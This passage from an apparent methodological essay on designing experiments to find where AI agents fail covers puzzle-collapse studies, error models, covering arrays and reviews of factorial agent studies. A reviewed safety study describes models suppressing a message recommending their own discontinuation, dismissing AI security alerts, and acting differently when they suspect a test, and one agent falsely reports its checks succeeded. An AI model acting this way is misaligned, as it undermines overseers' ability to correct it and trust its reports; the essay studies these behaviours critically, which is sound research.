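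The wording of the task also matters. Lawsen pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, so the models may have been attempting a harder task than the one the experimenters scored.

### Was the collapse a jump?

All-or-nothing scoring makes the decline steeper, because a single illegal move among 255 fails the whole attempt. But the error rate per move probably also depends on the number of disks. If the rate were constant, the first error would come at about the same move whatever the size of the tower, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. If these figures are averages over 25 attempts, chance would shift each by only about a fifth, which is unlikely to explain the difference.

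Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random sampling as the cause. They set the temperature of DeepSeek-R1 to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely token every time, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers and collapsed at nine. This doesn't show that the underlying decline is sudden. Without randomness, repeated attempts at the same puzzle are nearly identical, so the success rate at each size has to be close to 0 or 100%, and any decline will look like a jump. Small errors can also come from the model's fixed calculations rather than from sampling. In Blocks World, the model collapsed at four blocks with the temperature at zero, but not until 30 with ordinary sampling.

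Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a better account of the shape. They suggest that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets, build up over a long task until one pushes the output to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly occur. When q is 2, it simplifies to

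accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose accuracy is 50% at 100 moves. The formula then gives 94% at 50 moves and 16% at 200, whereas a constant error rate gives 71% and 25%. Accuracy thus stays near 100% for a while and then falls quickly, much as the word "collapse" suggests, but the curve has no break in it.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with three models, usually with 200 attempts at each length. For the Tower of Hanoi, they always used ten disks and varied only how many opening moves the model had to list. This separates length from the number of disks, which increase together in the usual version. They also shuffled the disk labels so a memorized solution would not help, and supplied an explicit algorithm. Accuracy declined smoothly and fitted the formula, but it fitted the constant-rate formula poorly. This is good evidence that the decline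 with length alone is smooth, at least for those models. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a version of the formula that assumes errors build up differently fitted about as well.

### Agents that move one disk at a time

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 as agents that moved the puzzle's disks through tool calls. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each call, and the model could see its full history. Both models collapsed at fewer disks as agents than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, even though an agent need not keep the whole puzzle in its output.

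The collapse in performance coincided with loops, in which agents kept returning to earlier positions and repeating the moves they had made there, even though they had access to the record. Multiplying the reliabilities of individual steps cannot describe this kind of failure, because the agent can undo a wrong move and fails only if it never escapes the loop.

The evidence for where the collapse occurs is weak because Su and colleagues ran only one trial at each size. The success rate at each size can therefore only be 0 or 100%, so even a gradual decline would look sudden. The evidence for the loops is stronger because a second study found them with another model. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns proposing the next few moves. The pair struggled from four disks upward, mostly making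 legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. One copy working in short stages did better, but it also failed consistently from about eight disks. Because each of its answers was short, this is further evidence against output limits as the main cause.

A log of repository states would show whether the repair agent was stuck in a loop or accumulating errors. This matters because raising the call limit helps an agent that is making slow progress but only wastes money on one that is looping.

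### Results from 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the puzzle experiments to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The study used nine puzzles, among them Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and graph coloring, and a program checked each solution in full. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, past a level of difficulty that differed for each puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact thresholds are probably out of date, but the study shows that the pattern continued in models released after early 2025.

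Their interpretation is less convincing. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, but every declining curve has a steepest point, including the smooth ones in the table above. A steep decline also cannot distinguish superficial pattern matching from genuine reasoning. They argue that genuine reasoning would degrade gradually, but they note themselves that a constant small error rate produces a sharp drop in long puzzles.

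One of their checking programs also seems too lenient. In Checkers Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the opposite color, but the published checker requires only that the middle square be occupied, so it would accept a jump over a piece of the same color. An error like this can raise the measured success rate more at some sizes than at others, which can move a threshold.

*LEAD* (2026) records attempts at these puzzles in more detail. The prompt includes the best strategy, and the model has to write both its move and the resulting position at every step, so the experimenter can tell a badly chosen move from a correct move followed by a mistake in updating the position. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move, which prevents earlier reasoning from interfering with later steps.

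### Reversals, changes of strategy and islands

An effect can also change direction within the tested range. Shojaee and colleagues found that standard models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones. A two-level experiment with only easy and hard puzzles would show no benefit from extra reasoning, or slight harm. Detecting the benefit requires a middle level, and a single one may miss it if the useful range is narrow.

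Other irregularities arise when an agent changes strategy. Raju and Netrapalli's formula described most of their tasks well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they forced it to follow one procedure, its results fitted the formula, which supports the explanation without proving it.

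A change of strategy may show up in other measurements even if the pass rate hardly changes. Jiang and colleagues define a boundary for groups of drones as where performance switches from one mode to another, and track several performance measures together. For the repair agent, a sudden rise in the number of files opened per run could be a sign that it has stopped following the error messages and started searching at random.

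Failures can also form islands, surrounded by conditions in which the agent succeeds. Plotting the River Crossing results against the number of pairs alone would misleadingly suggest such an island, when they actually show a strong interaction between the number of pairs and the boat's capacity. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, but reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty does not follow size, but the two cases also differ in boat capacity. With room for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 trips without breaking the rule. With room for three, no such simple pattern exists, and the puzzle gets harder up to five pairs and is impossible beyond that.

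The way an experimenter codes a factor can create false irregularities too. *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation* (Tosch, 2020) reports experiments on agents playing a version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of 108 bricks. If an experimenter coded the wall as a whole number with one binary digit per brick, neighboring numbers could stand for very different walls. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000), for example, changes four bricks. Performance plotted against this number would look jagged even if the agent responded smoothly to the number of missing bricks. Random seeds and fault identification numbers have the same problem, so they belong in the design as blocks, not as numerical factors.

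Tosch also describes settings that the game overwrites. If the program calculates the ball's direction from its velocity, a change to the direction alone disappears at the next time step, and the factor appears to have no effect. As one remedy, Tosch proposes that the software report an error whenever a change has disappeared after one step. This check would also be useful in a repair environment, for instance if the repository restores deleted files when the agent runs the tests.

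Real islands are hard to find when there are many factors. The game had over 1,500 adjustable attributes, and one of Tosch's agents used certain variables only in rare situations. Automated searches seldom found a change to those variables that altered the agent's behavior, even though Tosch, who wrote the agent, knew the variables mattered.

### How a quadratic curve misplaces a step

Suppose the repair agent succeeds 90% of the time up to a certain number of steps and 10% of the time beyond it. An experimenter who tests 4, 8 and 12 steps finds success rates of 90, 90 and 10%. With length coded as x = −1, 0 and 1, the quadratic equation that fits these log-odds exactly is

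log-odds = 2.2(1 − x − x²).

The equation crosses zero at x = 0.62, so the estimated 50% threshold is about 10.5 steps. But the three success rates, and therefore the estimate, would be the same wherever the drop occurred between 8 and 12 steps. If it occurred just after 8, the equation would predict 82% success for nine-step repairs and 63% for ten-step ones, when the true rate for both is 10%. The equation also predicts a peak of 94% at six steps that does not exist.

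More repeats at the same three lengths would narrow the confidence interval around 10.5 without bringing the estimate closer to the true threshold. Ten runs at nine steps would expose the error, since the equation predicts about eight passes and the agent would probably manage one. Without a fitted equation, the original results establish only that the threshold lies between 8 and 12 steps.

### Testing for a jump

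A lack-of-fit test compares the gaps between observed and predicted results with the random error expected from repeats. It needs more design points than the equation has coefficients, so the three lengths above are too few. Suppose instead that the experimenter runs six lengths 20 times each, with no limit on calls. The agent passes 18 runs at each of 4, 6 and 8 steps and 2 runs at each of 10, 12 and 14. A straight line in log-odds predicts 66% success at 8 steps and 34% at 10, but the observed rates are 90% and 10%.

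For each length, the test squares the difference between the observed and predicted numbers of passes and divides by the predicted variance. These values add up to about 15 here. If the equation were right, a total above 9.5 would occur only 5% of the time, so the equation fails the test. With ten runs at each length and the same success rates, the total would be about 7.6, and the equation would pass. Passing is weak evidence of smoothness in a small experiment. Failing shows that the equation is wrong but not that there is a jump, because a smooth plateau followed by a steep decline could give the same result.

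Runs at conditions just on either side of the suspected jump are more informative. Suppose success falls by 40 points between tool failure rates of 20% and 24%. A smooth decline should be roughly half as large between 21% and 23%, while a jump in the middle should still produce a drop of about 40 points. With 100 runs at each of the two new rates, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 20-point drop from a 40-point drop fairly well. No experiment can prove that a decline is instantaneous, but an operator only needs to know whether it occurs over a narrower range than the one over which conditions normally vary.

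Both sides should use the same faults, and the experimenter should look at each fault separately. The agent may succeed on every fault up to some length and fail beyond it, with a different limit for each fault. Averaging over many faults turns these separate jumps into a smooth curve. The average is the right basis for predicting how many repairs will fail in service, but it hides that the outcome of any particular repair is almost certain. An experiment on a single fault, in turn, may find a jump that would disappear in an average over a hundred faults.

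### Trees and treed Gaussian processes

If the jump is real, a classification tree is a simple alternative to a response surface. It works like the regression trees that analysts fit to simulations, but it separates passes from failures and doesn't assume that performance changes smoothly. A common rule is to choose the split that most reduces the average of 2p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate in a group. This quantity is zero when the runs in a group all pass or all fail.

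Three splits of a decision tree exactly isolate the failure that needs three hard conditions, but the first split looks almost worthless. With equal runs at all eight points, splitting on length gives pass rates of 90% and 70% and reduces the average Gini impurity by only 0.02. Splitting the long repairs on missing information reduces impurity within that group by 0.08, and splitting the long repairs with missing information on failing calls reduces it within theirs by 0.32. A tree that stops when the next gain is small may never make the first split, so it is safer to grow a large tree and then remove the branches that do not improve predictions on held-out runs.

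A tree also needs a fair number of runs, because each split leaves fewer in each group. A few different results can change the first split and everything below it. The tree predicts a single success rate for each region rather than interpolating, and the boundary between regions is placed arbitrarily between two tested values, so it works poorly where success declines gradually.

A treed Gaussian process combines the two approaches by splitting the range as a tree does and fitting a separate smooth surface in each part. Robert Gramacy and Herbert Lee developed it in 2008 for simulations of a NASA rocket booster, whose lift changes abruptly near the speed of sound. An ordinary Gaussian process uses one setting for how quickly the surface varies, so it must either blur a jump or allow rapid variation everywhere, which makes its predictions away from the jump unnecessarily uncertain. The treed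 version avoids this compromise and suits an agent that changes strategy between regions. But it needs enough points in every region to fit a surface there, takes more computing, and still approximates a diagonal boundary with a series of steps.

### Covering arrays

None of these models can detect a failing combination that no run has tested. A covering array of strength t guarantees that every combination of levels of any t factors is tested at least once. Six points are enough to cover all pairs of the five repair factors.

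| Point | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | + | + | + |

Suppose the agent fails whenever missing information (B) and many irrelevant files (D) occur together. It then fails only at point 5, where B, C and D are all high. It succeeds at point 4, which has B and C high, and at point 6, which has C and D high, so neither of those pairs causes failure on its own. Either B and D together cause the failure, or all three conditions do. One more design point with only B and D high would show which explanation is correct.

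The number of points in a covering array grows slowly with the number of factors. Six points cover all pairs of up to ten two-level factors, and 12 points cover all trios of up to 11. The 12-point Plackett-Burman design is a covering array of this second kind, so a screening experiment that uses it includes every combination of levels for any three factors without extra points. Regular fractions are also covering arrays because of their projection property, and the half fraction with E = ABCD has strength 4.

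Software testers developed covering arrays for programs that give the same result every time, so one run per point is enough. An agent's results vary, so each point needs several runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time at ordinary points and 10% at a failing one, three runs per point will usually tell them apart. The failing point will produce at least two failures 97% of the time, and an ordinary point only 3% of the time. But if the bad combination only lowers success from 90% to 70%, three runs will usually miss it. The six-point array is also better suited to finding failures than to measuring the effect of each factor, because it is unbalanced. Each factor is high at three points, but pairs of factors are high together at only one or two, so estimates of their separate effects are correlated and imprecise.

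The choice of t depends on how many conditions must occur together to trigger a typical failure. The best-known evidence for ordinary software comes from a 2004 NIST study by Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo, who examined failure reports and counted the conditions required for each one.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
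| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |

No failure in these four sets needed more than six conditions. An array of strength 3 would have triggered at least 89% of the failures in each set if the tested levels included the triggering values. The true share of failures that need many conditions may be higher, since reports include only failures that somebody noticed and traced.

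Tests of agents may need to cover larger combinations of factors than tests of ordinary programs. A software fault usually lies in a branch of code that runs only when a few specific conditions hold. An agent can also fail because many mild difficulties together use up its limit on calls, and all five factors may contribute to this. The six-point array above never has more than three factors at their hard level, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when four are hard. It takes little extra testing to add a seventh point with all five factors hard, where an agent whose difficulties accumulate is most likely to fail.

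## What factorial studies of language-model agents have found

Robot experiments have crossed environment factors in pairs, and puzzle experiments have varied one measure of difficulty over many levels. So far, few experiments with language-model agents have combined the two approaches by crossing several environment factors at enough levels to locate the boundary between success and failure. Most factorial experiments on these agents published in 2026 use factors with a few unordered settings, so they can rank the factors but can't locate a threshold within one.

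### Twelve influences on unsanctioned behavior

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 628,653 runs by 23 language models in 11 environments. It measures unsanctioned behavior, meaning actions the people in charge would disapprove of, rather than capability. In one environment, an assistant picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, the unsanctioned action is for a spam filter to dismiss a security alert about an AI. GPT-5 judged every run against a written description of the behavior.

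The experiment had twelve factors. Six are "strategic", because they change whether the action would serve an AI that pursues goals of its own.

| Strategic factor | Settings | Other factor | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated in the instructions | 2 | Instruction to avoid misaligned acts | 5 |
| Conflict between that goal and people's goals | 2 | Instruction to act alone or consult | 5 |
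| Threat to replace or restrict the AI | 3 | Instruction on how to reason | 6 |
| Human review of the AI's actions | 2 | Amount of irrelevant content | 2 |
| Whether the act would achieve its aim | 2 | Date of the scenario | 8 |
| Whether people can see the AI's reasoning | 8 | Name of the tag around the reasoning | 8 |

A full factorial would have about 7.4 million design points, so the experimenters drew each factor's setting independently at random in every run. Independent draws leave the factors nearly uncorrelated, and no two effects are systematically aliased. The experimenters weighted the draws toward settings they expected to produce more cases, so 75% of runs had a goal conflict and 89% had a stated goal. If both settings of a factor are equally noisy, an 89:11 split gives about two fifths as much information about that factor as an even split would.

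Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with one term for each setting of each factor and a separate intercept for each pairing of model and environment. They report odds ratios, which they consider more informative than differences in percentage points, since the latter treat a rise from 1% to 5% like one from 50% to 54%. An odds ratio of 2 describes both a rise from 1% to 2% and one from 33% to 50%. Odds ratios therefore make effects comparable across environments with very different base rates, but they don't show the number of extra incidents, which is 1 in 100 runs in the first case and 17 in 100 in the second.

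The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned acts, and instructions to act alone or consult. When goals and conflicts had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether a misaligned act would achieve its aim made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not weighing consequences closely. But the cues about effectiveness were subtler than the descriptions of conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the regression explained, and for most models the share was between 30 and 70%.

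These results rank the factors but do not locate a threshold. Even the ranking needs careful interpretation, since a factor's total effect depends on how many settings it has and how strongly the experimenters worded them. Several factors are also part of the agent's instructions rather than its environment.

### How much one environment can contribute

The results are less general than the number of runs suggests. The 11 environments are variations on six scenarios, and more runs in those six cannot show how a language model would behave in a seventh. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a better statistical model would let each factor's effect vary between environments and treat the environments as a sample, but this would require many more environments.

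The behavior was also unevenly spread across environments. Claude Opus 4.5 showed it in only two of the 11. All 678 of GPT-5's cases came from one environment, where the model compiles a review and fails to flag an incorrect automated decision. Some of these failures may stem from confusion about the task.

The most consistent trend, that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflict, depends heavily on a single environment. In it, a manager asks an email assistant to send a message opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned behavior. The Claude 4.5 models almost never withheld the message when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the manager for clarification first, which may well be what a careful assistant should do. When Järviniemi and colleagues removed this environment and three others with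 debatable definitions of misconduct, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. Most other effects hardly changed.

### Environments tuned until a behavior appears

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behavior, so the experimenters changed them until some appeared. This risks circular analysis, in which the search that produced an effect also serves as evidence for it.

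Suppose a model suppresses messages in 5% of runs, whether or not anyone threatens to replace it. An experimenter writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each ten times. The chance that the model suppresses messages in two or more runs of at least one version is about 83%. If the experimenter keeps that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%. Removing the threat then appears to have lowered the rate by 15 points or more, even though the threat had no effect.

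Fresh runs of both versions would expose this mistake, but they would not show that threats generally cause misconduct. Some wordings may really produce the behavior, but only in combination with the threat that was present when the experimenter chose them. Fresh runs would then confirm the difference between the two versions, even though a search without the threat might have found a wording that works only in its absence.

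Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each change on random combinations of factors and models, and kept the changes that raised the average rate. This is a good safeguard, but the uneven draws weaken it. Because 75% of the trial runs had a goal conflict, the search favored changes that raise the rate when there is a conflict, which could exaggerate the effect of conflict. The safeguard also does not make the environments typical of ordinary use.

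Capability tests carry the same risk if an experimenter makes the repair environment harder until the agent fails and then eases one condition at a time. The experimenter should reserve new faults for the main experiment and also adjust the difficulty on randomly drawn design points.

### When the model suspects a test

Some models wrote in their reasoning that the scenario might be a test. By the judge's count, Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 46% of the transcripts checked and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. Haiku's rate ranged from 11% in one environment to 96% in another. These rates probably underestimate how often the models treated the scenario as artificial, since a model may not write down every suspicion.

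Suspicion can distort comparisons between settings as well as the overall rate, because the factors affect how often the model suspects a test. Goal conflicts, threats, human review and effectiveness all changed the odds of suspicion, by a factor of two at most. Suppose a goal conflict raises the share of runs in which the model suspects a test from 30% to 45%, and the model misbehaves in 20% of the other runs but never when it suspects a test. The rate of misconduct falls from 14% to 11%, so the conflict seems to make the model safer. In deployment, where the model has no reason to suspect a test, the conflict might have no effect or a harmful one.

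Discarding the suspicious runs does not reliably correct for this, because the conflict also changes which runs remain. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how suspicion affects behavior with the other factors held fixed, but their data were too weak to settle it. A more direct approach would be to make realism a factor, with plausible and obviously artificial versions of the same scenario, and check whether the other factors' effects differ between them.

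### Interactions left out of the analysis

The regression had no interaction terms. In an exploratory test, Järviniemi and colleagues checked whether effectiveness mattered more when the model had a stated goal, when nobody reviewed its actions, or under particular reasoning instructions, and found nothing significant. They did not study interactions further, arguing that interactions are harder to estimate, are probably smaller than main effects and would often average out across models and environments.

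Interactions between factors can be strong in every environment and still average to zero, if they are positive in some environments and negative in others, so averaging out is a weak reason to ignore them. One of the 66 pairs of factors is also an obvious candidate for an interaction, because a conflict with the AI's assigned goal should matter more when the instructions contain that goal.

Leaving out an interaction also makes the estimated main effect of one factor depend on how often each setting of the other occurred. If a threat multiplies the odds of misconduct by 4 when there is a goal conflict and has no effect otherwise, a main-effects model would give an odds ratio of roughly 2.8 when 75% of runs have a conflict and about 2 when half do. Neither estimate is correct for runs with a conflict or for runs without one.

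A further check suggests that the equation misses much of what could be predicted. For a few pairings of model and environment, the experimenters repeated randomly chosen combinations until each had 30 runs, which let them estimate how well a perfect predictor could do. On average, a regression that included the twelve factors and some details of each environment explained about half of what a perfect predictor could. Some of the rest may come from interactions and from details the equation omitted, such as which documents the model received. The transcripts are public, so anyone can fit the missing interactions without new runs.

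*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) also left interactions out of its main model, although its full factorial design could estimate all of them. The agents played a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or took the smaller reward and ended the run. The four factors were whether the agent could see what other agents did, its assigned age (child, adult, senior or none), its assigned liking for marshmallows (four settings), and whether it had to question itself before deciding. Each of eight model families was tested in all 64 conditions, for a total of 84,540 runs, or about 165 per cell.

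Agents took the early reward in about 17% of runs. A logistic regression estimated the chance that an agent would take it at each step, given that it had waited until then. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds at each step by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.60. These differences accumulate over a run. If an agent with an adult persona had a 0.2% chance of taking the reward at each of 20 steps, it would take it in about 4% of runs, while an agent with a child persona would take it in about 29%. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds at each step by 10%, and seeing other agents made no detectable difference.

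Only the visibility of other agents is clearly a condition in the environment. The personas and the self-questioning rule are instructions, so their large effects show that rewording the instructions changes the agent. Visibility might still matter in combination with a persona. The gap between agents that could see each other and agents that could not was smaller in runs without personas, but nearly every agent in those runs waited to the end, which left little room for a gap.

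A step count could have a threshold, but 82% of agents waited through all the steps, so there is no step by which half had given up. It is also unclear when the others gave up, because two of the figures that Bogdanov and colleagues report conflict. They give a median of about 17 steps among agents that took the reward, and an average waiting time of 16.5 steps for all agents. The 82% account for at least 15.7 steps of that average, so the others must have waited fewer than five steps on average. The models, which include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

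### Tools that replace one another

A smaller experiment shows how useful a full table of results can be. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation passed if the Lean compiler accepted it and a language model judged its meaning faithful. The experiment varied whether the agent had each of three things: compiler feedback, a search tool for Lean definitions, and drafts from a specialized translation model. These factors are parts of the agent, not its environment, but their effects are calculated in the same way.

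| Other tools | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Draft translations | 24.5% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33% | 62% |
| Both | 36% | 60.5% |

The main effects are +32.3 points for feedback, +6.8 for search and +0.9 for drafts. Search adds 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 with it, so its main effect is a poor estimate in either case. Zhang and colleagues report the whole difference, −11.1, as the interaction, whereas Yates would have halved it to about −5.6. The interaction remains on the odds scale, where search multiplies the odds of success by about 1.9 without feedback and by 1.05 with it.

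The likely reason is that the tools supply overlapping information. Compiler error messages also show whether a definition exists and what type it has. The logs fit this explanation, since adding search to feedback cut compiler calls by more than a quarter but barely changed accuracy. Feedback also has an advantage because compiling is half of the pass rule, and only the agents with feedback could check whether their work compiled before finishing.

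The cell with no tools is not strictly comparable with the others because Zhang and colleagues filled it with the score from a single answer, assuming that an agent without tools would do no better. If such an agent had scored 24% after several steps of reflection, the conclusion about feedback would hold, with an effect of about +31 points, but the effect of drafts would fall to about −0.1 points, so the small benefit of drafts is not secure.

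Tools that are either present or absent have no threshold, but the experimenters also recorded success against the number of steps used. The agent with all three tools had solved nearly half the statements by step 8 and solved few more after about step 14, so its 50% threshold for the step limit is a little above 8. This assumes that an agent told it had only eight steps would behave as it did with 24.

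### One run for each combination

In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, built statistical models of people playing a cooperative word game. The design crossed six factors, which were the agent, the task (predicting a player's next move or simulating whole games), which of two measures to optimize, three levels of reasoning effort, three ways to split the data, and full or halved training data. Each of the 144 combinations had one run. Most of these factors are settings of the agent or its assignment, and the amount of training data is most clearly a condition of the environment. Halving the data clearly hurt performance in only one of the four combinations of task and measure.

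Raising effort from the lowest to the highest level increased the median number of newly processed tokens from about 29,000 to 92,000 for Claude Code, and from 70,000 to 171,000 for Codex. After correction for multiple tests, effort had no significant effect on the assigned measure of quality in any combination of task and measure. This is weak evidence that effort does not help, because the estimated trend was upward in all four combinations and two of the trends had uncorrected p-values below 0.05.

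The experiment did not repeat any combination, so it cannot separate real interactions from chance variation between identical runs. The main analysis covered 18 runs at a time and estimated six coefficients. The error estimate came from the remaining 12 degrees of freedom, so it included any interaction between effort and the data. Repeating even a few combinations several times would have given a direct estimate of chance variation.

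He and colleagues also combined quality, cost and time into one score, which fell as effort rose in all eight analyses. Half of the score's weight penalizes cost and time, so the score was almost bound to fall if quality stayed level. The result mainly reflects the added cost and time of more effort, and another operator might give quality more weight.

The study dropped four runs because too many of the simulated games broke the rules, for instance by forming words from letters a player did not have. In the most extreme case, an agent at maximum effort reported that its own checks had succeeded. These are agent failures, so an experiment on success probability should count them. Dropping them makes the conditions that produced them look better than they were.

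### Problem size and problem structure

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied the problem that agents had to solve. Each agent faced a simulated system of variables with meaningless names and had to find which ones directly caused an outcome. It had a budget for passive observations or experiments, in which it set some variables and saw the result. The study included 6,727 runs with 13 models, but the comparisons of problem size and structure used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

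To test the effect of problem size, Liu and colleagues increased the number of variables from 6 to 18. The agent never found the exact set of direct causes at any size, so the pass rate could not show a threshold or a trend. On more detailed measures, the number of variables the agent left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5, while its accuracy on those it did resolve stayed roughly level, with recall of 0.48 for the smallest systems and 0.44 for the largest. Liu and colleagues conclude that size mainly limits how much of the problem the agent investigates. But the number of variables tripled while the number unresolved less than doubled, so the agent may have covered a larger share of the bigger systems. The budget also grew with size, so that larger systems would not be harder simply because the agent ran out of money.

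Agents made a different kind of error in systems where one variable affects the outcome only through another. Changing the first variable changes the outcome, so an experimenter must hold the second fixed to discover that the first is not a direct cause. Failing to do so accounted for 44% of the classified errors in systems with such indirect paths and 1% in systems without them. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since systems without indirect paths have few indirect causes to mistake for direct ones.

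Indirect paths seem to add a second weakness without removing the first. The share of errors from never testing a variable fell from 69% to 42%, but it would have fallen to about 39% if the new kind of error had simply been added to the old mix, so the drop does not mean that the agent tested more. Liu and colleagues report size and structure separately, so it remains unclear whether agents do worse on large systems with indirect paths than the two effects together would predict.

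The classification of errors also depends on what counts as evidence. In systems with linear effects, 94.4% of classified errors arose before the agent had a proper comparison to interpret, but this headline figure leaves out the passive observations the agent bought. When Liu and colleagues ran the appropriate regression on those observations themselves and gave the agent credit for the answer, the share fell from 94.0% to 31.3% on the runs with stored data, so the agents had often bought enough data but failed to analyse it.

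### A budget with a threshold

The same benchmark also varies the budget, a numerical condition, across four levels, which comes closer to locating the boundary between success and failure. The next table shows the share of runs that found the exact set of causes in systems with nonlinear effects, along with a scripted solver's results on the same problems.

| Budget | Agents | Scripted solver |
|---|---|---|
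| 1× | 9.7% | 82.0% |
| 5× | 37.5% | 94.0% |
| 25× | 67.3% | 96.7% |
| 125× | 72.9% | 96.7% |

The 50% threshold lies between 5 and 25 times the smallest budget. Interpolating the log-odds against the logarithm of the budget puts it at about 10 times. No tested budget reaches the 80% threshold, and the last fivefold increase added less than six points, so even larger budgets might never reach it. The solver's results show that the smallest budget was usually enough for a competent strategy, so this boundary reflects the agents' ability far more than the shortage of money.

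The threshold also depends on the agent's tools. In systems with linear effects, an agent without tools found the exact set in 17% of runs at the smallest budget and 78% at the largest. With four basic statistical tools, it found the exact set in more than 78% of runs even at the smallest budget, so its 50% threshold was below the tested range. A second set of tools, for checking conclusions about causal structure, made no difference at the smallest or largest budget.

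Another experiment crossed three versions of the instructions with a limit on how much data the agent could buy at once. The three versions gave very different results without a tight limit, but indistinguishable results when the limit was close to the sample size needed for a reliable test. At that limit, the agent ran properly controlled experiments under all three versions. Tightening the limit raised exact recovery from 21% to 64%. Success peaked at a limit of seven units of data per purchase, when a reliable test needed about 6.6.

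### Crossing two numerical conditions

Locating a boundary between two numerical conditions requires varying them independently, which is often hard with text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical proofs of different depths, where depth is the number of steps from the given facts to the conclusion. In the original data, proof depth and text length had a correlation of 0.97. At that correlation, separating their effects takes about 17 times as many runs as it would if they were uncorrelated.

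The remedy was to ask several questions about the same text. A text written for a four-step proof can also support questions that need three steps, two or one, so depth varies while length stays fixed. This reduced the correlation between length and depth to almost zero. Both factors then lowered accuracy, with coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth on the log-odds scale, though these sizes are comparable only for the units and ranges tested. The study tested models answering single questions, not agents, and it estimated the two slopes without drawing a boundary. The technique would still suit agents well. For example, a repair experiment could place faults of different lengths in one repository and keep the number of files constant.

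*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) aimed to map "failure frontiers" for models that search long texts. It crossed ten text lengths with ten positions for the relevant facts and two versions of the instructions, which makes 200 quizzes per model. Each combination got only one quiz, so a single failure may be chance, and a surface fitted to all the results would be more reliable than any individual result. Length was measured as a percentage of each model's maximum, so a frontier at 60% can mean very different amounts of text for two models.

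*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in grid-based games with a limited view, unreliable sensors and rules that changed during play. With all these difficulties present, the leading models succeeded less often as the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10. Each size had 50 runs, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For each model, the paper then pooled runs from all its experiments and fitted a logistic regression to find which of nine features best predicted winning or losing. The regression ranks the difficulties, but it can separate their effects only to the extent that the experiments varied them independently.

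*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) has the design best suited to locating a boundary. It estimates a fixed agent's success rate over a grid of two task settings, including the size of the state the agent has to track, and plots the results as a phase diagram. Runs between neighboring grid points would locate the boundary more precisely and help distinguish a sudden drop in success from a steep but smooth decline. The experiment also compares the step at which the agent's record of the world first goes wrong with the step at which its actions start to fail. If the record usually fails first, giving the agent a correct record at every step should move the boundary toward larger states. Adding a third factor, whether the agent uses its own record or a correct one, would test this.
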